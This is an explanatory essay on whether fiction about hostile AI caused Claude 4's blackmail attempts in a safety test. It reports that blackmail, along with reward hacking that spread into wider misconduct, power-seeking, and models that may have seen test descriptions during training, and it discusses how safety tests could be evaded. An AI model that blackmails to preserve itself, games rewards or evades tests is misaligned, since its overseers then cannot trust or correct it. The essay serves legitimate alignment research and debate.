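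In May 2026 Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical post on a discussion forum, quotes similar suggestions that the company's leaders had made earlier. In a January essay, Dario Amodei worried that science fiction about AI rebellions might lead models to rebel. In February, three senior employees called the Terminator and HAL "bad role models" and wrote that AI assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips. A model is unlikely to mention paperclips unless it has learned from people's writing about AI. But saying this early in training is very different from acting on it in a finished product.

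News outlets made Anthropic's claim sound more certain than it was. The headline of Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, left out the company's "we believe". In October, Silicon Canals corrected an earlier article that had presented science fiction as a proven cause.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the evidence for Anthropic's statement in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think Claude 4 fell back on what it had learned in pretraining when it had to act on its own, because its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was attached to the character called Claude. They also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about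 admirable AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories were not about blackmail.

The improvement lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, during which misconduct fell further. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training had not caused the problem. But they used only the part of post-training meant to make the model harmless, so other parts, such as training on coding tasks, might still have contributed.

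The good stories could have reduced the blackmail whatever its cause, so their success doesn't show that bad stories caused it. The forum post suggests two other explanations. The model may have learned from stories about human blackmailers, in a scenario where the affair is included only to tempt it. Or post-training may have given it a weak tendency to seek power. Anthropic's most efficient remedy, which had even less to do with hostile AI, was a small set of conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. It cut the average rate of misconduct in three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent.

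To test its claim that text about hostile AI is the source of the blackmail, Anthropic would have to pretrain a model without that text and see whether it still resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues instead worked with models that were already pretrained.

### Results that point the other way

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that later training can easily undo the effect of documents, though they did not repeat Tice's experiment. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. After the researchers changed just 164 of the examples to favour profit, that figure fell to 13 per cent,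 though the model still endorsed the charter when asked.

If a few examples can outweigh so much text, good stories offer limited protection, but the effects of hostile stories should be just as easy to override. Anthropic's improvements may have lasted because its later training encouraged the same behavior as its documents.

Misalignment can also arise without stories. The simulated agent that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing dry tomatoes had learned nothing from fiction. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that learning to earn rewards by cheating on tasks can lead a model into other misconduct. Documents that broke the association between cheating and bad character prevented this wider misconduct.

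A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article relied on the third step of the misalignment argument. That step doesn't depend on the text a system was trained on, so removing *The Terminator* from the training data would not refute it. Nobody has measured how much of the misalignment in current systems comes from text about AI, so calling such text the main source is a guess.

### What developers could change

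Developers could filter text about hostile AI out of the training data. In Tice's experiment, this reduced misaligned answers and hardly affected the model's general abilities. But a model trained without any text about misalignment may also fail to recognise it, and would be little help to anyone studying it. If the model were connected to the internet, it could also find the filtered text there. The forum post proposes removing stories about psychotic machines but keeping essays on why an AI might seek power, since a capable system could learn the same lesson from the Spanish conquest of the Americas.

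The case for filtering is stronger for descriptions of safety tests and security measures. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a misaligned system is more likely to make a mistake and get caught if it has to work out for itself how to evade them. Transformer also describes a compromise in which developers keep the hostile stories but label them as bad examples. Filtering works only if it catches roughly 90 per cent of the harmful text, whereas a model trained on labelled bad examples might learn to recognise unlabelled ones.

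Adding text about well-behaved AI worked much better than filtering in Tice's experiment. Adding it only in the last 1 per cent of training was nearly as effective, so a company could try it without retraining a model from scratch. The models' average score on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

The effect depends on the kind of text added. Tice and colleagues also tried 5,219 old works of fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these were much less effective than documents about high-stakes choices. Anthropic's stories did help, perhaps because they explained the character's decisions or because the models were more capable. The documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues closely resembled the test questions, so they may improve test scores more than behavior in other situations. They also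 did not prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

Good scores can also be misleading. Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer blackmail people in the test, but Silicon Canals points out that later models may have seen descriptions of the test during pretraining.

### Asking people to write less

Some people conclude that everyone should write about AI more cheerfully. In Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen quoted Anthropic's statement and wrote that the social return to a positive world view had never been higher. Others on social media blamed AI systems' misconduct on the people who warn about AI.

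A single author would achieve very little by not writing about hostile AI. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of text about misaligned AI, roughly as much as 40,000 novels, and found a rise of six points at most. The Claude 4 transcripts suggest that a small amount of unusually specific text can matter more. Researchers who publish such transcripts could mark them so that developers can exclude them from training data, without affecting human readers.

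Getting everyone to stop talking about hostile AI would be impossible, and the existing stories would remain. Silence would also keep voters and legislators from hearing an argument they need to judge, and it would discourage criticism of AI companies. That would benefit the companies, which is a reason to be wary when they blame the internet for their models' behaviour. Futurism's *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of blaming humanity at large for its own product.

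Novelists who wrote about killer robots decades ago did not know that anyone would train a machine on their books. Developers choose the training text, how to train the model and whether to release it. If a company believes that certain stories make its product dangerous, it can remove them, add better ones or hold the product back. Turner doesn't seem to favor silence either, since he was still warning the public about extinction a year and a half after his essay.
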